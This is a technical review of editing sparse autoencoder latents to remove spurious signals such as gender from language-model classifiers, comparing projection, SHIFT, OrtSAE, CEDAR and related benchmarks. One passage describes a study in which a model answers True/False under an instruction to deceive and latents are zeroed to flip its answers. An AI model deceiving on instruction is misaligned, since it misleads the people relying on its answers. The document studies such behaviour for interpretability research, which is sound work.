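In *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), the SAE's reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original embeddings and a normalised squared error of 0.21, which implies an error about 46% as long as the embedding. By comparison, the main latent edit removed only 5.7% of the embedding's length.

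Errors of this size affect what a model does. When Gao and colleagues replaced one layer's embeddings in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents, the model's prediction loss rose to what they would expect from a model trained with a tenth of the compute. So if a researcher discards ε and a profession classifier gets worse, the researcher can't tell whether removing gender or replacing the embedding caused it.

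*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this confusion in another way. To measure a latent's effect, it compares the edited reconstruction with the unedited one, so that both lack ε. That is a fair measurement, but someone repairing a classifier should add the error ε back. This also restores any gender information that the SAE failed to represent, because that information is in ε.

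### The same biography, edited both ways

In the running example (a = b = 1, ρ = 0.5), projection subtracts 1.5·v, which includes part of the profession feature. If an SAE has a latent with decoder direction v and its encoder estimates b perfectly, zeroing that latent subtracts only 1·v and leaves u intact.

The table gives the readings along u for three nurses' biographies with different gender strengths.

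| Gender strength b | Before | Projection | Zero the latent for v | Zero the latents for v and −v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |

The head that predicts "nurse" above 0.8 misclassifies all three biographies after projection but classifies them all correctly after both latent edits. Both edits are necessary because latent activations can't be negative. If the model represents women as v and men as −v, each gender needs its own latent, and zeroing only one leaves the other gender's signal intact.

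This one-sidedness is useful when two features share an axis. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) trained a small network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions, then trained a TopK SAE on its embeddings. Two of the features pointed in almost opposite directions (cosine −0.9998). One latent, whose direction lay along their shared axis, fired on every input that contained only the first feature and on none that contained only the second. Zeroing it changed the network's output for the first feature 535 times as much as it changed the outputs for the other features on average, and had no effect on inputs that contained only the second. Projecting out the shared axis would have removed both features. But someone who chose this latent to remove the second feature, because its direction lay along that feature's axis, would not have removed it.

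With only two features that aren't parallel, the oblique projection x − (q·x)v gives the same result as a perfect latent edit, because q·x also equals b. But this projection requires knowing u, and it doesn't extend to a dense embedding in superposition. For the other features not to affect q·x, q would have to be perpendicular to all their directions, which is impossible once those directions span the space. An encoder can do better than a linear reading because its negative offset or TopK rule can keep a latent at zero when its only input is a little interference.

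When gender and profession are associated, gender remains partly predictable even after a perfect latent edit. This is because the edit preserves the information about gender that profession carries, as TC-LEACE does.

### When the encoder gets the amount wrong

The benefit of the latent edit comes from the coefficient it subtracts. If the encoder estimates the gender coefficient as z instead of b, the edit leaves (b − z)v in the embedding, and the reading along u becomes a + ρ(b − z).

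| Estimate z | Gender left, as a multiple of v | Reading along u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the latent fails to fire) | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.09 |
| 1 (correct) | 0 | 1 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 (the same as projection) | −0.5 | 0.75 |

We should expect an L1 penalty to make latents underestimate feature strength. For a single feature of strength b and a latent activation z, training minimises (b − z)² + λz, which gives z = b − λ/2. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls this shrinkage and tries to avoid it by computing whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires.

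Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by keeping each input's set of active latents fixed and refitting only their activations. Refitting tended to raise activations in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. When Bal repeated the test on the toy network, activations rose by 22.5% on average with an L1 penalty and were essentially unchanged with TopK. The original L1 activations were therefore about 82% of the refitted ones, which is the basis for the table's second row. The Pythia SAEs in the biography experiment also used an L1 penalty, so their edits probably subtracted too little.

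The ideal edit would give x − b·v. The latent edit, which uses z as an estimate of b, differs from this by (b − z)v, and projection differs by −ρa·v. Both errors lie along v, so for any fixed head, the latent edit distorts the score less when |b − z| is smaller than |ρa|. In the running case, this holds for any estimate between 0.5 and 1.5.

At the typical overlap of 0.035, the latent edit's estimate of the gender signal would have to be within 3.5% of the true value to beat projection, so an 18% underestimate would do worse. But projection picks up interference from every active feature, not just profession. With 50 others active at full strength, the total interference is about a quarter of the gender signal, and the latent edit could have an error almost that large and still do better than projection. A latent edit therefore has the most to gain when one causal feature strongly overlaps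 the spurious one, or when many features are active at once. When there is little interference, projection already subtracts nearly the right amount.

### Where orthogonality still matters

If the encoder's estimate is exact, the latent edit works equally well at any overlap short of 1. But overlap makes the estimate harder to get right. Suppose that an SAE credits gender with an amount s too much and profession with s too little. The reconstruction is then wrong by s(v − u), and its squared error is

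2s²(1 − ρ)

That is 2s² when the directions are perpendicular and 0.2s² when their cosine is 0.9. In the second case, the same mistake adds a tenth as much to the loss, so there is less training pressure to correct it.

Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, has a standard guarantee that a code is unique if it is sparse enough and the directions overlap little enough. If μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions, and a code has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 active entries, then no other code with as few active entries gives the same embedding. For the guarantee to cover a code with 50 active latents, every absolute cosine would have to be below about 0.01, well under the typical 0.035. Sparse coding often succeeds well beyond this worst-case limit, but the guarantee doesn't establish that a real SAE has found the right coefficients, and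 the overlap between its learned directions has to be measured.

Orthogonality also affects how well a head works on the edited embedding. Suppose a head reads along u, and its training set contains only nurses with a gender strength of 1 and professors with a gender strength of 0. Its reading is 1.5 for the nurses and 0 for the professors, so training puts the threshold at 0.75. A perfect latent edit lowers the nurses' reading to 1. They are still on the correct side, but only 0.25 from the threshold instead of 0.75, because the threshold was based on readings that included the interference. If u and v were perpendicular, the edit would not have changed the reading.

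Later layers of a language model can adapt to interference in the same way. In the network trained on Wikipedia passages, for example, subtracting exactly what "December" contributes would also make "Christmas" harder to recover. Marks and colleagues include an optional retraining step after their edit because the edit may disrupt the classifier's use of the intended signal.

Later layers also make the effect of an edit depend on its context. In Gemma-2-2B, Hoang and colleagues found that removing the same latent from different prompts rarely changed the model's output scores in a consistent direction, even though the subtracted vector always lies along dᵢ.

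### Choosing which latents to edit

An SAE's latents are unlabeled, so someone has to decide which ones represent gender. One approach is to use gender labels to rank latents by how differently they fire on women's and men's biographies, or by their weights in a gender probe. These rankings have the same weakness as the difference of means. If β is 0.77, a latent that fires at strength 1 for nurses and never for professors averages 0.77 higher for women, and may rank just below the true gender latent. As with the difference of means, the remedy is to compare women and men within each occupation, which also requires profession labels.

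Attribution asks how much a latent affects the output. For a linear head with weights w, zeroing latent i changes the score by exactly

−zᵢ(w·dᵢ)

In a deeper network, researchers replace w with the gradient of the output with respect to the embedding, which makes the formula an approximation. On two prompts that Templeton and colleagues examined, attribution correlated at about 0.81 with the measured effects of zeroing latents, compared with 0.12 for activation alone.

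*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared gradients with linear probes across four pairs of language models and SAEs. Among single-latent edits that had some effect, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 91–97% of cases, and the probes in 17–35%. The probes read only the last token, so they predict no change from editing a latent that fires only on earlier tokens, which may partly explain their very low score.

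Zeroing a latent has no effect if its activation zᵢ is already zero, so choosing latents only by how well their decoder directions align with a probe's weights can select ones that don't matter. Tiwari and colleagues tested this selection method on a language model that had to answer "True" or "False" under an instruction to deceive. Of the 16 latents that aligned best with a truth probe, only 2 were among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Zeroing 16 latents that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked highly only on probe alignment and 1% for random ones. The 13% result is partly expected, because the researchers had selected those latents for their influence on the answer. Stronger evidence comes from a method that considered both alignment and how strongly the latents fire, but not the model's gradients. Zeroing the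 16 latents it selected flipped 17.6% of the answers.

A latent with high attribution can be legitimate, since a good profession classifier should depend heavily on profession latents. Marks and colleagues therefore combined attribution with human judgement in their SHIFT method. They used the profession labels to find the latents that most affected the classifier's loss, 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. After examining the text that activated each latent and the words it promoted, they judged 55 of the Pythia latents and 43 of the Gemma latents irrelevant to profession. For comparison, they also selected latents automatically by their effect on gender classification in the balanced set, which requires data where gender and profession don't always coincide.

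| How researchers choose latents | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Difference in activation between women and men, or a gender probe | Gender |
| The same comparison within each occupation | Gender and profession |
| Attribution to the profession classifier's loss | Profession |
| Attribution followed by human reading | Profession, plus a person's judgement of each latent |
| Attribution to gender accuracy on balanced data | Gender, on data balanced by profession |

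Having a person choose which latents to edit can work even when the training set contains only male professors and female nurses, where LEACE, SPLINCE and TC-LEACE all fail. The SAE learned its latents from general text, in which gender and profession vary separately, and a person recognises which latents concern gender. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can disagree. Their judgement is also partly about the encoder, because the activating text shows what makes a latent fire. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains that zeroing the latent removes only what the decoder adds. A latent that fires on "she" and "her" may still have a decoder direction that contains some of the profession feature.

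## Are sparse autoencoder features nearly orthogonal?

The more two decoder directions overlap, the harder it is for an SAE to estimate how much of each one an embedding contains. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) cites an argument that training may not recover the true features unless the dictionary is close to orthogonal. Whether real dictionaries meet that standard depends on which overlaps we measure.

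### Mean and maximum coherence

The mean coherence of a dictionary with n latents is the average squared cosine between its decoder directions:

μ_mean = Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)² / (n(n − 1))

The sum covers all ordered pairs of different latents. The maximum coherence, μ_max, is the largest absolute cosine of any pair. The mean and maximum can be very different. For example, in 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma-2-2B's embeddings, 65,536 random directions have a typical absolute cosine of 0.02. Adding a copy of one of these directions would barely change the mean but would raise the maximum to 1.

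The compressed-sensing guarantee that a sparse code is unique depends on the maximum absolute cosine similarity, μ_max. If two different codes, each with at most K active latents, gave the same embedding, their difference would have at most 2K nonzero coefficients sᵢ, and the sum of sᵢdᵢ would be zero. The dot product of that sum with the direction whose coefficient is largest in magnitude equals that coefficient plus at most 2K − 1 other terms, each no larger in magnitude than μ_max times the coefficient. These terms can cancel the coefficient only if (2K − 1)μ_max is at least 1, so the code is unique if K is below (1 + 1/μ_max)/2.

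With 20 active latents, every cosine would have to be below 0.026. The largest cosine in a dictionary of this size must be at least 0.020 (the Welch bound), so only an almost perfectly even arrangement of directions could meet that limit. With 70 active latents the limit is 0.007, which no dictionary of this size can meet.

The guarantee also assumes a given dictionary, but a different one might fit the same embeddings. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) matched the latents of separately trained SAEs and found that only some had a close counterpart in the other SAE. Many of the unmatched latents were still interpretable.

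### What the training loss rewards

The standard loss has terms for reconstruction accuracy and activation sparsity, but none for the angle between decoder directions. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that sparsity discourages duplicate encoders. Two latents with the same encoder weights always fire together, so merging them gives the same reconstruction with fewer active latents. But two latents with the same decoder direction can fire on different inputs, and the loss does not directly penalise that.

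Sparsity can even create overlap. Suppose two perpendicular features are both present at strength one. Representing them with separate latents gives an L1 penalty of 2, while a single latent pointing halfway between them gives only 1.41. This merged latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each original direction. Under TopK, it uses one of the k places instead of two. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this result for reconstructions of equal quality.

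*A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates feature absorption with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all four directions. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general feature, the SAE merged the general feature's direction into the latent for the specific one. An SAE's latent directions can therefore overlap more than the features they are supposed to represent.

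### Overlaps in trained dictionaries

A common measure is the cosine between each latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbour's, averaged over all latents. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. The average was 0.549 for a ReLU SAE and 0.354 for a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs. Random directions would average about 0.09. Results were similar for Llama-3-8B, at 0.517 for ReLU and 0.327 for BatchTopK.

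μ_max is at least this average, so the uniqueness guarantee for the BatchTopK SAE on Gemma covers only codes with one active latent, while the SAE used about 70.

Zhang and Wang searched over 600 SAEs, including several publicly released families, for pairs of latents with a cosine similarity above 0.7. These pairs were concentrated among the latents that account for the largest share of activation. In the median SAE, a latent in the top quarter by share of activation belonged to 1.64 times as many such pairs as the average active latent. Gender is common and easy to detect in biographies, so its latents may well be in that top quarter.

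*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found an average cosine of only 0.57 between the encoder and decoder vectors of the same latent in SAEs for text embeddings, but this is weak evidence about overlap between different latents. The paper interprets the figure as a departure from orthogonality, because the two vectors would be identical if all features were perpendicular. Latents that overlapped less with others did tend to have more similar encoder and decoder vectors. However, Zhang and Wang explain the low cosine differently. Language-model embeddings cluster around a large average vector, and a latent's encoder has to be nearly perpendicular to that average to avoid firing on almost everything.

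*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SAE directions are approximately orthogonal under a modified dot product that uses the matrix (DDᵀ)⁻¹, where the columns of D are the decoder directions. This is equivalent to stretching the space until the dictionary covers every dimension equally. If the stretched directions have equal lengths, their average squared overlap is as low as the Welch bound allows, whatever the SAE has learned. The result also doesn't show that the directions are nearly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product, which determines how a latent edit changes a head's reading.

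A typical pair of latents is probably close to perpendicular, as Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2, but a latent and its nearest neighbour often are not. For a particular edit, researchers can calculate the cosines between the gender latent and the profession latents that the classifier uses. Even a cosine of zero would not guarantee separate effects on the output, because later layers can change the angles. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) therefore distinguishes similarity between decoder directions from similarity between the changes they cause in a model's output.

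### Miller and colleagues' theorem

Miller and colleagues tried to make edits more selective by adding a penalty to the reconstruction loss of a TopK SAE:

λ Σ (dᵢ·dⱼ)²

Here the sum counts each pair once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Their theorem explains why this might help. It assumes that an embedding is an exact sum of features and that the model reads each feature by taking a dot product with its direction. If an intervention raises feature j by δ, the reading of feature k changes by δ(dₖ·dⱼ). Squaring these changes, adding them up over all k, and averaging over j gives δ²(n − 1)μ_mean. The theorem converts this into a limit on the squared difference between the output probabilities that a perfectly isolated intervention would produce and the ones the model produces:

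average squared difference ≤ ½‖A‖² [B + δ²(n − 1)μ_mean]

The matrix A turns features into output scores, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. B is the expected squared interference before the intervention. If K randomly chosen features are active, with independent strengths of mean zero and variance σ², B equals Kσ²(n − 1)μ_mean. Reducing the mean coherence, μ_mean, therefore lowers both terms.

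Miller and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 12 features in 8 dimensions. Less coherent dictionaries had smaller mismatches, but they note that the bounds were not tight. The bound is even weaker for a realistic dictionary with 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions, where (n − 1)μ_mean is at least 27 no matter how well training spreads the directions. The squared difference between two sets of probabilities cannot exceed 2, so the bound is informative for this dictionary only when ‖A‖δ is below about 0.38.

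The theorem also suits inserting a feature better than deleting one. Zeroing a correctly measured latent removes the interference it was causing, so the expected mismatch cannot rise under the theorem's assumptions and the random activations just described. The bound does not reflect this because it adds the change in interference to the original amount without accounting for cancellation. For deletion, low coherence matters more because it helps the encoder measure the latent correctly.

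### Swapping names in maths problems

For their main experiment, Miller and colleagues started with a pretrained SAE for Gemma 2 2B that had 65,536 latents, 20 of them active at a time. They fine-tuned four versions on MetaMathQA, a collection of maths problems, with λ set to 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴. To save computation, they applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen latents at each training step.

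They then froze each decoder, inserted the SAE after layer 13 of 26, and fine-tuned the language model around it. The later layers received the SAE's reconstruction without the reconstruction error. This is very different from editing an untouched model, because the rest of the network could adapt to the new dictionary.

Overlap was highest without the penalty and fell steadily as λ increased. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths problems, did not differ significantly between the four models. It was just below the 66.5% to 77.7% others reported for 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on the same data.

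To test interventions, they found 12 latents for male first names and chose 30 GSM8K problems about men or boys. Wherever the model activated the latent for the original name, they turned it off and activated another name's latent at a fixed strength of 200. They tested every ordered pair of names on every problem, which gave 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in 74.9% of answers with the strictest penalty and 62.2% without one. Accuracy stayed between 60.1% and 65.8% across all penalties and insertion strengths tested.

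This shows that the replacement worked more often, but not that it disturbed other features less. Accuracy is a poor test of disturbance because, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, the name doesn't affect the arithmetic. They also measured disturbance more directly, using the share of the original answer's tokens that reappear in the same order after the swap, and the divergence between the latents used in the two answers. Lower divergence means less disturbance.

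| Penalty λ | Share of original tokens kept | Divergence in latents used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strictest penalty did slightly better than no penalty, but the intermediate ones did worse on both measures, even though they reduced overlap. If overlap were the main cause of the disturbance, we would expect steady improvement as overlap fell. The evidence is also weaker than the number of cases makes it look, because the cases reuse the same 30 problems and 12 latents, and there is only one fine-tuned SAE for each penalty.

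Swaps between five animals gave more encouraging results. The share of tokens kept rose from 0.761 without the penalty to 0.819 with the strictest penalty, and accuracy rose from 62.8% to 72.5%. For locations, the share barely changed, but the divergence fell from 0.236 to 0.182. In a smaller test on Llama 3.2 1B, stricter penalties again made the new name appear more often, and the two strictest removed the old name more reliably.

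With the strictest penalty, the SAE used only about two-thirds as many latents as the version without a penalty. An automated test of whether descriptions matched the latents' activations found no significant difference in interpretability.

### Other ways to reduce overlap

Korznikov and colleagues' OrtSAE penalises only each latent's largest cosine similarity with another latent. To save computation, it searches for that other latent within a random group of 8,192. The table compares OrtSAE with other SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested subsets of its latents so that each subset can reconstruct the embedding by itself. Absorption is the rate at which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one fires in its place. The last column is the *SAEBench* score for removing spurious correlations, where higher is better.

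| SAE | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Variance explained | Absorption | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.549 | 78.4% | 0.371 | 0.144 |
| BatchTopK | 0.354 | 84.3% | 0.220 | 0.308 |
| Matryoshka | 0.148 | 81.1% | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| OrtSAE | 0.112 | 83.6% | 0.095 | 0.322 |

OrtSAE reduced overlap almost to the level of random directions and lost less than one percentage point of explained variance compared with BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE had more overlap than OrtSAE but removed spurious correlations better. In both this table and Korznikov and colleagues' results on Llama-3-8B, SAEs with less absorption always had higher removal scores.

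Jin and colleagues found the same order in a separate comparison on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Their method, C²R, adds a training penalty when latents with similar decoder directions share a feature across a batch of inputs. It gave the lowest nearest-neighbour cosine, 0.099, compared with 0.104 for OrtSAE, 0.187 for Matryoshka and 0.333 for BatchTopK. Yet Matryoshka again had the least absorption and the highest removal score, 0.117, ahead of C²R at 0.105, OrtSAE at 0.086 and BatchTopK at 0.035. Reducing overlap seems to help mainly when it also reduces absorption, though a handful of SAE types is too few to be sure.

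Jin and colleagues also found that 4.61% of OrtSAE's latents never fired, compared with 0.90% for C²R and 0.06% for BatchTopK. This loss is small unless one of those latents would have represented the feature someone wants to remove.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) instead pushes each latent's encoder vector to be perpendicular to the decoder directions of other latents. This is closer to what editing requires, because the gender latent's activation will be correct if its encoder doesn't respond to profession, even if the two decoder directions overlap. A dictionary with more latents than dimensions can't satisfy this condition for every pair, and the paper applies it only to the most general latents.

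### When features really are related

Forcing decoder directions apart could misrepresent features that really do overlap. Suppose that u and v have a cosine of 0.5, as in the running example, but a penalty has made the profession and gender latents perpendicular. If the gender latent keeps the direction v, the profession latent has to point along s, the part of u that is perpendicular to v. A biography with both features at strength one is then

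u + v = 1.5v + 0.87s

The SAE can reconstruct this perfectly, but only if the gender latent has an activation of 1.5. Zeroing that latent leaves 0.87s, with a reading of 0.75 along u, the same as after projection ablation. The penalty has therefore removed the expected advantage of editing a latent. Reconstruction error would not reveal the problem, although a biography with only the profession feature would now need two active latents instead of one.

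Some overlap probably reflects real relationships, as with "Christmas" and "December" in Prieto and colleagues' networks. Zhang and Wang found that latents with more similar decoder directions also had more similar descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.42. But merging a general feature into a specific one also produces similar latents with related meanings, so this correlation doesn't show how much of the overlap comes from the model rather than from training the SAE.

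The type of penalty matters too. Miller and colleagues square every cosine, so their penalty is as large for opposite directions as for duplicates. That could be a problem if a model represents women and men along v and −v, because the two latents should then point in opposite directions. C²R penalises only positive cosines. It also barely penalises latents that point in unrelated directions, and when Jin and colleagues removed this safeguard, a score for how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predictions fell from 0.963 to 0.844.

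A dictionary can also tolerate overlap if the encoder selects latents one at a time. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes an SAE that selects one latent, subtracts its contribution from the input, and selects the next to fit what remains. This encourages separation between levels of a hierarchy while allowing overlap within a level. In tests on images of handwritten digits, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that this method's dictionary was more coherent than those of standard SAEs, meaning its features overlapped more. Its reconstructions still kept improving as the dictionary grew, while those of the standard SAEs levelled off.

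### Can a rotation do the same job?

Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, argue that much of the apparent entanglement in image-text embeddings comes from using the wrong coordinates. Their method, CEDAR, subtracts the average embedding, rotates the result, keeps the k coordinates with the largest absolute values, sets the rest to zero and rotates back. It learns the rotation that makes this reconstruction most accurate. The new axes are exactly perpendicular, and there are only as many of them as the embedding has dimensions.

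The table compares CEDAR with SAEs on image embeddings from CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space. It shows how many coordinates or latents each method needed, on average, to reach the same reconstruction error.

| Method | Coordinates or latents available | Active with 25% of variance unexplained | Active with 35% unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEDAR | 768 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
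| TopK SAE | 6,144 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 6,144 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 6,144 | 8.1 | 3.4 |

CEDAR matches the TopK SAE when a rough reconstruction is enough, but needs many more active coordinates for a more accurate one. We would expect this if CLIP has more features than dimensions, but it isn't proof, because a larger dictionary can also reduce the number of active coordinates by storing common combinations of features.

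In a study using eight images, 23 participants generally preferred CEDAR's lists of concepts to those from a Matryoshka SAE. This suggests that a rotation can find recognisable concepts, but Kubaty and colleagues did not test whether removing one of them leaves the others intact.

Since CEDAR's axes are perpendicular and its coordinates are centred on the average embedding, setting one coordinate to zero is mean ablation along that axis. This works well if the gender and profession feature directions are perpendicular, and a larger dictionary is then unnecessary. But if their cosine is 0.5, no rotation can give each its own axis, and deleting the gender axis removes 25% of the profession feature's squared length.

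## Do latent edits remove spurious signals from language-model classifiers?

We can also test latent edits directly by making one and seeing how the classifier behaves. Marks and colleagues did this with SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), which they applied to the classifiers they had trained only on male professors and female nurses. Two later benchmarks adapted SHIFT.

### How SHIFT works

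Marks and colleagues built each classifier by averaging a language model's embeddings over all the tokens in a biography and training a linear head on the average. They took the embeddings from layer 4 of Pythia-70M and layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B. They picked layer 22 because the biased head generalised worst there, which left the most room for improvement.

SHIFT zeroes the latents that strongly affect the classifier's loss on the biased training set but that a person judges irrelevant to profession. Researchers can then retrain the head on the same biased set, using the edited embeddings.

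The latents with the largest effects form a "feature circuit", which accounts for much of the classifier's behaviour. These latents came from SAEs at several points in every layer and, for Pythia, also from an SAE at the word embeddings. Marks and colleagues estimated each latent's effect with gradient-based attribution. They averaged the gradient at ten values between zero and the latent's activation, because a single gradient underestimated some effects in the early layers.

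The researchers removed one Pythia latent because it fired on female-related words in women's biographies and made the model more likely to predict "husband" and "née". They kept another that fired on "RN" and "nurse". In a separate survey, people rated the latents most involved in the Pythia classifier 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for the most involved neurons.

The researchers removed 55 of the 67 latents in the Pythia circuit and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit. Removing a latent in an early layer also changes what later layers compute, so the change to the head's input is not just a sum of decoder directions.

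### What happened to the classifiers

The table gives results on the balanced set. The oracle is a head trained on balanced data with correct profession labels.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random latents | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
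| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 84.3% | 5.6% |
| Latents chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrain the head | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

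With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched the oracle on both models. Retraining could have brought the bias back, because gender still predicted the label perfectly in the training set, but the new heads' predictions matched gender only about 52% of the time. The edit had evidently weakened gender enough for the heads to rely on profession instead. Marks and colleagues did not report training a new gender probe on the edited embeddings, so gender may still have been readable from them.

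### Damage that retraining repaired

Before retraining, the edited Gemma classifier's worst-group accuracy was 50.0%, although it had almost stopped using gender. Because the four groups are equal in size, we can calculate average accuracy on male professors and female nurses from the table by adding the match with profession to the match with gender and subtracting 50%. This average fell from 99.6% to 77.5%, while average accuracy on female professors and male nurses rose from 35.8% to 74.5%.

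The group at 50.0% must be one of the last two, since otherwise its partner's accuracy would exceed 100%. The other must then be at about 99%. This lopsided result suggests the head's threshold was in the wrong place, so it misclassified about half the members of one profession as the other. We should expect something like this after zeroing 43 of the 46 latents that mattered most to the head, because training set the threshold with their contributions included.

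The edit therefore caused collateral damage that a new head could repair. Retraining the head raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9%, so profession must still have been linearly readable from the edited embeddings. With the original head, worst-group accuracy would be 50.0%. Replacing each activation with its average instead of zero might have moved the threshold less. The table would not show damage to features that this task does not need.

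### The baselines and the missing one

The concept bottleneck is the strongest alternative that Marks and colleagues tried. It computes the cosine similarity between a biography's embedding and those of 20 task-related keywords, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and trains a head on those 20 numbers alone. A person therefore chooses the relevant concepts to keep, instead of the irrelevant ones to delete as in SHIFT.

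The bottleneck's head was fitted to its new inputs, so it is fairer to compare the bottleneck with SHIFT after retraining. In that comparison, SHIFT's worst-group accuracy is higher by about 6 percentage points on Gemma and 21 on Pythia. Without retraining, SHIFT reached 50.0% on Gemma, compared with 86.7% for the bottleneck. A bottleneck of 20 words needs much less compute than a set of SAEs, and on Gemma it achieved most of the improvement.

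The neuron baseline is less informative than it looks because Marks and colleagues ablated as many neurons as latents, and a single neuron usually accounts for less of a model's behaviour. In their experiments on grammar, about 100 latents explained most of Pythia's performance, while explaining half of it took around 1,500 neurons. Still, ablating neurons in Gemma lowered worst-group accuracy below that of the unedited classifier, so the problem was not just a weak intervention. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in classifying gender were also useful for classifying profession.

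The random baseline is weak too. In each of the Pythia SAEs, fewer than half the latents fired on a test batch of 512 tokens, so removing many of the randomly chosen latents would have changed nothing.

The table includes no linear erasure method, since such methods fail when given only the biased training set. But the SAEs were trained on general text, and a researcher could use similar text to estimate a gender direction, delete it from the biographies' embeddings and retrain the head. The experiment shows that editing latents can repair a biased classifier, but without that comparison it doesn't show that editing latents works better than deleting a direction.

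### Deleting the words instead

The blog post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that this task is too easy to be a good test. Pronouns and titles reveal most people's gender, so an SAE that detected only individual words might be enough to do well on it.

The post reports a test of this on Pythia. Of the 55 latents that SHIFT removed, 10 came from the SAE at the word embeddings, before the model has combined any words. Removing only those 10 gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the 76.0% from removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave 58.5%.

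An even simpler method, which uses no SAE, is to delete pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and train a new head. On layer 1 of Pythia, this reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group, close to the 93.1% and 89.0% from SHIFT with retraining. The match was less close on layer 4, the layer Marks and colleagues used, where deleting words gave 86.5% overall accuracy.

This is a strong objection to using the experiment as evidence that SAEs are necessary, but weaker evidence that SHIFT can only detect words. Ablating the 45 later latents still more than doubled worst-group accuracy from its original 24.4%. The Gemma experiment also used no word-embedding SAE, although latents in Gemma's early layers may respond to single words too.

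SHIFT also lets a person discover a spurious signal by reading the circuit, whereas word deletion requires knowing about the signal already. But a convincing test would need a spurious feature that no list of words captures.

### Two automated versions

Having a person read every latent is too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. *SAEBench* therefore adapts SHIFT into two automatic tests, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP).

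SCR starts with a biased probe, such as one trained on male professors and female nurses. It ranks latents by how much their average activation differs between examples with and without the spurious attribute, then zeroes the top N. The normalised score is the fraction of the accuracy gap between the biased probe and the oracle that the edit closes.

TPP does not involve a spurious correlation. It trains a separate probe for each of several classes, such as four professions, and finds the N latents whose removal most damages each probe. If D(c, k) is the loss of accuracy on class k's probe after removing the latents chosen for class c, the score is the average over all classes c of

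D(c, c) − (average of D(c, k) over the other classes k)

A score is high only if the latents capture most of what the probe uses, which *SAEBench* calls completeness, and other probes do not depend on those latents, which it calls isolation. A low score does not show which of the two is missing.

| | SHIFT | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the edits | Many points in the model | The layer that the probe reads | The layer that the probe reads |
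| Choice of latents | Effect on the loss, then human judgement | Difference in average activation | Damage to a class's probe |
| Labels for the unwanted attribute | None | Required | None, but needs class labels |
| Retraining after the edit | Optional | None | None |

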